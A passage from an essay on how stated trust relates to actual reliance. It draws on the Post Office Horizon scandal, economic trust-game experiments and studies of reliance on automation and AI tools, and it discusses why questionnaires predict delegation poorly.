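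Compensation has come late, and some of those affected died before their claims were decided. More than 14,000 claimants under the Horizon schemes had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### Whether one can complain of betrayal

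The traveller put the chance of failure at 0.70, so if the operation fails, she can hardly say that she never expected it. If the doctor was honest about his experience and did his best, she has no complaint against him, and it would be absurd to call the failure a betrayal.

A patient who relies on a doctor she doesn't trust still has grounds for complaint if he lied about his experience or left halfway through her treatment to take a telephone call. Her doubts don't cancel his commitment to her as his patient, so they are a very poor defence for breaking it. This supports Kelsall's view that betrayal depends on relying on someone's commitment rather than on trusting him to keep it. She may feel less shocked than a patient who trusted him, but he has wronged her just as much.

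In the subpostmasters' case, we have to separate the software from the organization that imposed it. Horizon could no more betray them than a faulty till could. But Fraser describes co-operation as an important part of their contractual relationship with the Post Office, and they needed that co-operation to find out why their accounts were wrong. A subpostmaster who thought Horizon worthless could still count on the Post Office to investigate honestly, and could reasonably feel betrayed if it insisted without looking that she must have made a mistake or stolen the money.

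The families of the Lion Air pilots could have made a similar complaint about Boeing. The pilots had no expectations of MCAS, but they expected Boeing to tell them about functions that could push the nose down. Because they had made no decision about MCAS, they had no chance to prepare for it, which strengthens the complaint.

Safeguards make betrayal less likely, but someone who uses them can still reasonably complain if the other party breaks its word. If American inspectors had found hidden missiles, their government could have protested that the Soviet Union had broken its promise. But an official who had insisted on inspection because she expected cheating would have felt vindicated rather than betrayed. Whether the baker can complain also depends on what the courier agreed to do. If he is only slow on his first morning, she has learned what the trial was meant to show. But if he throws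 the bread into a ditch and still bills her, he has cheated her, even though she had no opinion of him when he set out.

### Why continued use is poor evidence of trust

Subpostmasters had to use Horizon to run a branch, so their use of it doesn't show which of them trusted it, or how much. Every branch could have used it every day for ten years even if no subpostmaster trusted it.

Measuring trust only among the people who still use a system can mislead, because those who distrust it may have left. Suppose that half of all subpostmasters trusted Horizon, and that one in ten of the others gave up their branches because of it. The proportion of remaining users who trusted Horizon would rise from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent, although nobody had come to trust it more. If those who left had also been the ones who complained, complaints might fall too.

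The Post Office's own use of Horizon is no better as evidence of trust. In July 2016, its board approved a strategy that described its IT as "not fit for purpose, expensive and difficult to change". An organization may keep using a system it thinks is poor just because the system is difficult to change. The Post Office's public statements are not much help either, because an organization that has prosecuted people on the basis of its accounts has strong reasons to express confidence in them, whatever its employees privately think. In the same month, its solicitors wrote to the claimants that investigations consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in branches as the most likely cause of shortfalls. At the trial, its barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a fault in Horizon.

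Better evidence comes from what people do when they have some choice. A subpostmaster who kept her own paper records, or spent an evening on the phone to the helpline, was doing more than the system required, and she would have had less reason to do it if she had trusted Horizon. The most informative evidence comes when an alternative appears. If a helicopter brings an experienced surgeon to the mountain clinic while the doctor is still washing his hands, and the traveller asks the surgeon to operate instead, her choice shows only that she trusts the surgeon more. To find out how little she trusted the doctor, someone would have to know whether she would still have chosen the surgeon if he had been only slightly better.

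## What experiments show about stated trust and actual reliance

Researchers can ask people how much they trust someone or something, give them a real choice about whether to rely on it, and see how well the answers predict the choice. They often report the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if the people who say they trust more also rely more, and close to 0 if their answers are unrelated to how much they rely.

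Many of these studies have found correlations between stated trust and actual reliance that are much nearer to 0 than to 1. That could mean people decide whether to rely on others for reasons besides trust. But it could also mean that the researchers asked a poor question, picked a poor act to compare the answers with, or studied too few people.

### The investment game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the game that economists usually use to study reliance between strangers. Two people in separate rooms each receive $10. The first, the sender, can pass any part of her money to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she passes. He can then return as much or as little as he likes. If she sends all $10, he will have $40, and he could either give her half, which would leave them both better off, or keep everything.

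The sender and recipient play once, and neither learns who the other is, so the sender can't count on a contract, a threat or the recipient's concern for his reputation. If she thinks he cares only about money, she should send nothing.

Thirty of the 32 senders sent something, according to the summary on EconPort, a teaching website for experimental economics. They sent $5.16 on average, and five of them sent everything. Of the 28 recipients whose partner sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, senders lost a little money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later experiments have had the same result.

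Economists often call the amount sent in a trust game a measure of trust, though strictly it measures reliance. It is convenient because sending is voluntary and senders can vary the amount by the dollar.

### What students said and what they sent

The General Social Survey, conducted in the United States since 1972, includes a question about whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. Social scientists have used answers to such questions to explain economic growth and government corruption. In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) tested whether the answers predict what people do with real money.

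Glaeser and colleagues asked Harvard undergraduates whether most people can be trusted or one can't be too careful, along with 136 other questions. Three or four weeks later, the students met their partners and played a version of the investment game in which senders had $15 and the experimenters doubled what they sent. Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than those who had said one can't be too careful. The margin of error was about two dollars either way, so the true difference could be zero or fairly large. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a small positive relationship.

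The survey had twelve measures of trusting attitudes, including two long scales developed by psychologists. Only two of the twelve predicted how much students sent, and both asked about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. With twelve measures, one or two could predict this by chance. But these two predicted how much students sent to strangers and not to friends, which is what one would expect if the answers reflected students' attitudes toward strangers.

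This suggests that part of the gap comes from comparing the answer to a general question with a specific act. A student who hears "most people" may think of her room-mates, drivers in Boston or politicians. Her opinion of any of them is poor evidence of what she thinks of the young man she has just met, or of whether he will split $30 with her.

The amounts sent also did not reflect some differences in trust. Of the 96 senders, 68 sent the full $15. Some of them may have been sure of getting their money back and others only fairly confident, but those who were sure could not send more.

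In a second experiment, Glaeser and colleagues told each student that an assistant would drop an envelope containing $10, addressed to the student, in a public place such as Harvard Square. They then asked how much this was worth to her. The more she expected a passer-by to post the envelope rather than keep the money, the closer her valuation should have been to $10. The correlation between these valuations and the amounts sent in the game was only 0.16.

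So two acts that both seem to call for trust in other people were only weakly correlated. If a general tendency to trust were all they had in common and mattered equally to both, its correlation with each would be about 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.4 gives the correlation of 0.16 between them. Even a perfect questionnaire about general trust would then have a correlation of only about 0.4 with either act. Questions about past behaviour, such as how often students lent money or left their door unlocked, had a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent.

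Students who gave trusting answers to the general questions did return more money when they were recipients, with a correlation of 0.34. Perhaps people judge what others would do partly by what they would do themselves, so that saying "most people can be trusted" is better evidence of how trustworthy the speaker is than of how far she will rely on others.

Weber, McEvily and Radzevick note that only a few studies have compared what people say about trust with what they do in such games, and that these studies generally find little relationship between the two. If so, the Harvard result was not a fluke, though other studies that used the same general questions would have had the same problem.

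### Sending money out of kindness

A sender may also give money out of generosity. If she sends $4 in the original investment game, her partner gets $12, and she may think this a good use of $4 even if she expects nothing back.

Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated the two motives by adding a control game with the same rules, except that the recipient can't return anything. Nobody can send money in the control game in the hope of a return, so only the extra money that people send in the ordinary game can be a sign of trust. Ashraf et al. report that Cox found this extra to be a fairly small part of the total. An earlier experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy had a similar result.

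Cox had different people play each game, so his comparison shows how much generosity contributes to the amounts sent on average, but not which senders were being generous. If someone says that strangers can't be trusted and then sends $5, a researcher doesn't know whether the sender acted inconsistently or meant the money as a gift.

The same method produced a very different result when Cox and Cary Deck used a game in which the first player could only opt in or opt out. According to EconPort, 17 of 30 people opted in when their partner could reward them for it, compared with 2 of 30 when the partner couldn't, so generosity can explain very little of the opting in. The 17 were too optimistic, since 13 of their partners left them with nothing. The results of the two games may differ partly because people who can choose any amount can be slightly generous, by giving away a dollar or two, which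 an all-or-nothing game doesn't allow.

### Confidence in oneself

People deciding whether to leave a task to a machine can often do it themselves, so their opinion of their own skill also matters. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray published a study in which people ran a simulated pasteurizing plant, either by hand or with an automatic controller. The participants' use of the controller followed the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves.

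We would expect this of sensible people. If success and failure matter equally whoever does the work, the delegation threshold is the trustor's own chance of success. Suppose one pharmacist gives the checking software a 0.80 chance of getting through the night without a serious mistake and gives herself 0.90. Her colleague, who has flu, gives the software 0.60 and herself 0.50. The first pharmacist should do the checks herself, and her colleague should leave them to the software. A researcher who asked them only about the software would find that the pharmacist who used it trusted it less than the one who didn't.

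Better questions about the software wouldn't remove gaps of this kind, but a researcher can allow for them by also asking each person about her own ability.

In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who did take advice, people who *liked* the automated aid more than the person came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trusting one adviser more than the other predicted whose advice people followed. By then, they may have been judging each piece of advice against the image itself.

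In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the usual names for the two ways of getting reliance wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is using it too little. Both terms describe reliance relative to how good the machine is, so a person can misuse a machine even when her reliance matches her trust. For example, a driver who stops looking for cyclists in the dark because he wrongly thinks his car can detect them is relying on the car as much as he trusts it. He needs better information about the car, whereas a driver who knows it can't detect cyclists but is too tired to look for them needs to pull over.

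### Studies in which trust and reliance move together

Some experiments, unlike the others, have found a connection between stated trust and reliance. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of nearby terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make mistakes raised both their trust and their reliance, even when neither was warranted.

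Drzakowski had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and let them hand the search to an automatic screener. How much they trusted the screener predicted both whether they used it and whether they monitored it for errors. This is close to the pharmacist's situation, because the students could do the work themselves and had to decide whether to delegate it and whether to check the screener's work.

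In an online experiment reported in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (2023), Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave participants a simulated medical X-ray task with advice they described as coming from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. Participants said they trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. The advice was perfect at first, then contained mistakes, then was perfect again. Participants' reported trust and their willingness to follow the advice both fell after the mistakes and later recovered, and participants forgave all three advisers about equally.

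*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* describes a similar result in a task where people estimated how many malignant cells a simulated scan contained. After mistakes, people agreed less with the recommendations and reported less trust. They underrated the support throughout, estimating its reliability at about 77 per cent when it was 90 or 100.

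These results contradict the ones from Harvard less than they seem to. The X-ray experiments tested whether average trust and average reliance changed together, while Glaeser and colleagues tested whether the individuals who reported more trust relied more. Suppose three people rate their trust in an adviser at 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 and follow his advice 80, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively. After he makes a bad mistake, each of them lowers the rating by 2 and follows the advice 20 percentage points less often. Average trust and average reliance have fallen together, yet both before and after the mistake, the person who reports least trust relies most, and the correlation between trust and reliance across the three people is −0.5.

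This can happen if people use rating scales differently, so that one person's 5 means the same as another's 7, or if they differ in how confident they are in their own work. In either case, a given person may still rely less when she trusts less. A hospital that wants to know whether a fault has damaged its staff's trust in some software can therefore learn something by asking them before and after the fault, though it will learn less about which of them will use the software.

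### Being told how reliable a system is

Asking people about trust might itself change what they do, for example by making them watch a program more closely. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 149 participants, who made decisions about patterns in images with the help of an AI system. Some answered questions about trust before the first block of images and others only before the second, and the questionnaire was long for some and short for others. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often participants agreed with the system or how quickly they worked.

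The questionnaires don't seem to have distorted behaviour, at least in this task, but the trust they measured correlated only weakly with reliance. Reliance did match the level of reliability that the experimenters had told participants to expect. Schrills and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on trust as a general predictor of how far people depend on AI.

Another reading is that the questionnaires did not measure the kind of trust that mattered. If I tell you that a program is right nine times in ten and you believe me, your degree of trust, understood as a probability, is 0.9. You may still tick a low box because you dislike computers, while a neighbour who believes the same thing ticks a high one to be polite, but it would be sensible for you both to follow the program's advice equally often. On this reading, people relied on the system about as much as they trusted it,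 and the scores varied for other reasons. Researchers could test this by asking people how many of the next ten recommendations they expect to be right, and checking whether their answers predict what they do.

### Seventeen army aviators

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study for the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had seventeen military aviators do four tasks at once on a computer: keep a target in view, manage resources, answer communications and monitor a system for faults. The aviators could hand any of the tasks to automation whenever they liked, and the computer prompted them to do so when they were doing badly. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes.

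The aviators filled in one questionnaire beforehand about their readiness to trust automation, and another after each trial about the automation they had just used. Neither questionnaire predicted whether they delegated a job on their own initiative, whether they accepted a prompt, or how long they left the automation on. The type of job mattered much more. In the 68 trials, the aviators chose to delegate resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times.

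Workload mattered too. When aviators accepted a prompt, they had rated their workload at 20.8 on average, compared with 15.9 when they ignored one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save their attention for other tasks. A busy aviator may trust the automation no more than before, but he expects to do the task worse himself or to neglect the other three tasks, so he is readier to hand it over. Here delegation does seem to vary separately from trust.

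The study is weaker evidence that trust made no difference. After each trial, the aviators rated the automation as a whole, though they had decided about the four jobs separately. An aviator who trusted it to track a target but not to handle the radio had to combine both opinions in one score. The sample was also small, as Ranes and colleagues acknowledge. With seventeen people, a correlation must be nearly 0.5 before researchers can confidently distinguish it from chance.

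The automation's actual reliability made no clear difference either. Aviators used it about as much when it was 70 per cent accurate as when it was 90 per cent. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough. If so, the aviators may have trusted the more accurate version more without using it more, because both were above their threshold for using it. They may also have been unable to tell in five minutes which version they had.

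### Hands on the steering wheel

In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) filmed the hands of 25 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself through eight near misses, such as another car cutting across a junction. The researchers scored each person's hand position around the time of a collision alert, from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel). They treated a higher score as a sign of lower trust, because an earlier study had found that drivers who reported less trust held the wheel higher.

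The car behaved the same way for everyone, but the two groups received different instructions. The average hand score was 3.60 in the first group and 2.45 in the second, a large difference, but both groups reported about the same trust on the questionnaires. Petkac and colleagues conclude that the first group trusted the car less, and that behaviour reveals something about trust that questionnaires do not capture.

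But Petkac and colleagues had told the first group to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake, and the second group only to be ready to take over if the system asked. Holding a steering wheel because an experimenter said to does not show what a person thinks of the car, just as typing her totals into Horizon did not show what a subpostmaster thought of Horizon. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have affected behaviour directly, but they discuss this only for the second group.

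Comparing people within each group avoids this problem, because everyone in a group heard the same instructions. Petkac and colleagues found almost no connection between hand position and any part of the questionnaires. The exception was the second group, where drivers who reported less distrust held the wheel higher, with a correlation of −0.65. This is the opposite of the assumption behind the hand score. The result may be due to chance, because the group had only about a dozen people and the researchers tested several correlations.

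Drivers in both groups also raised their hands slightly as the danger approached. Petkac and colleagues interpret this as a gradual loss of trust, but it may not be. Raising one's hands takes little effort and could prevent a crash, so even a driver who is almost sure that the car will stop has good reason to do it, like the pharmacist who sets her alarm to check on a good locum. Hand position would be better evidence of trust if holding the wheel meant giving up something drivers valued, such as finishing a text message.

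Petkac and colleagues suggest that people may have partly forgotten how they felt by the time they filled in the final questionnaire, after all eight drives, but say they didn't test this.

### Surveys of people who use AI tools

Surveys that ask people whether they use AI and whether they trust it have also found a gap between the two outside the laboratory. In the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, most respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to, but more distrusted the accuracy of their output than trusted it. In an international study published the same year by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more people said they regularly used AI than said they were willing to trust it.

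Totals like these can show that some people use a tool without saying that they trust it. If 80 per cent of a group use a tool and 30 per cent say they trust it, at least 50 per cent use it without saying they trust it. The totals don't show what those people use it for. A programmer who tests every function an AI tool writes and one who lets it change a bank's live records unchecked would both count as using AI, though the first needs very little trust in the tool and the second needs a great deal.

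The breadth of the word "AI" causes a further problem. Someone who says he isn't willing to trust AI may be thinking of self-driving cars or software that rejects job applicants, while the AI he uses every day corrects his spelling. Comparing his answer with his daily use repeats the mistake of the "most people" question, because it compares a general attitude with a particular act. Some employees also use AI tools because their employer requires it.

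The percentage of people who "trust" a tool also depends on where researchers draw the line. If people rate their trust from 1 to 7 and many choose 4, counting only answers of 5 or more as trust gives a much lower percentage than counting 4 as well, even though the answers are the same. People who choose 4 may also have no view of the tool, rather than thinking it is mediocre.

Changes from year to year can also come from changes in who uses a tool, as could have happened among subpostmasters. If programmers who don't trust a tool start using it because their colleagues use it, use will rise and the proportion of users who trust it will fall, even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

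### Comparing a yes-or-no act with a scale

Trust comes in degrees, but a person either delegates a particular task or doesn't. That difference alone keeps the correlation between trust and delegating below 1, even when trust completely determines who delegates. Suppose trust in a machine is normally distributed across a large group, and everyone above a certain level of trust delegates while everyone below it doesn't. If half of the group delegates, the correlation is about 0.80. If nine in ten delegate, it is only about 0.58, because most of the differences in trust are then among people who all delegate.

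Self-confidence further lowers the correlation between trust in the machine and delegation. Suppose everyone follows Lee and Moray's rule, delegating whenever they trust the machine more than themselves, and the questionnaires contain no errors. If trust and self-confidence vary independently and by the same amount across people, the correlation is about 0.56 when half the group delegate and about 0.41 when nine in ten do.

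A study of seventeen people would probably miss a correlation of 0.41. With 149 participants, Schrills and colleagues would almost certainly have detected one, so their result is harder to attribute to chance or to the form of the act. But their participants had all been told how reliable the system was, so their expectations may have differed too little for a questionnaire to detect.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by letting people delegate in smaller amounts. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment of this kind with about 100 Americans. Players sort puzzle pieces as they pass on a conveyor belt. They begin with all the work and can hand any share of it to a robot called Otto, changing the share whenever they like. The belt runs at a speed that lets each player sort 80 per cent of the pieces alone. After every 20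 pieces it stops, and the players say how much they trust Otto and how much they trust their own ability.

Otto never puts a piece in the wrong place, but depending on the round he is fast enough to sort only 20, 50 or 80 per cent of his share. The players answer questions about this robot and this task within moments of acting, so the questions are specific and the players have little time to forget. The experiment also measures reliance on a scale as fine as the one for trust, but players can still use the reliance scale differently. Someone who thinks Otto is slightly better than she is could reasonably give him either slightly more than half the pieces or as many as he can handle.
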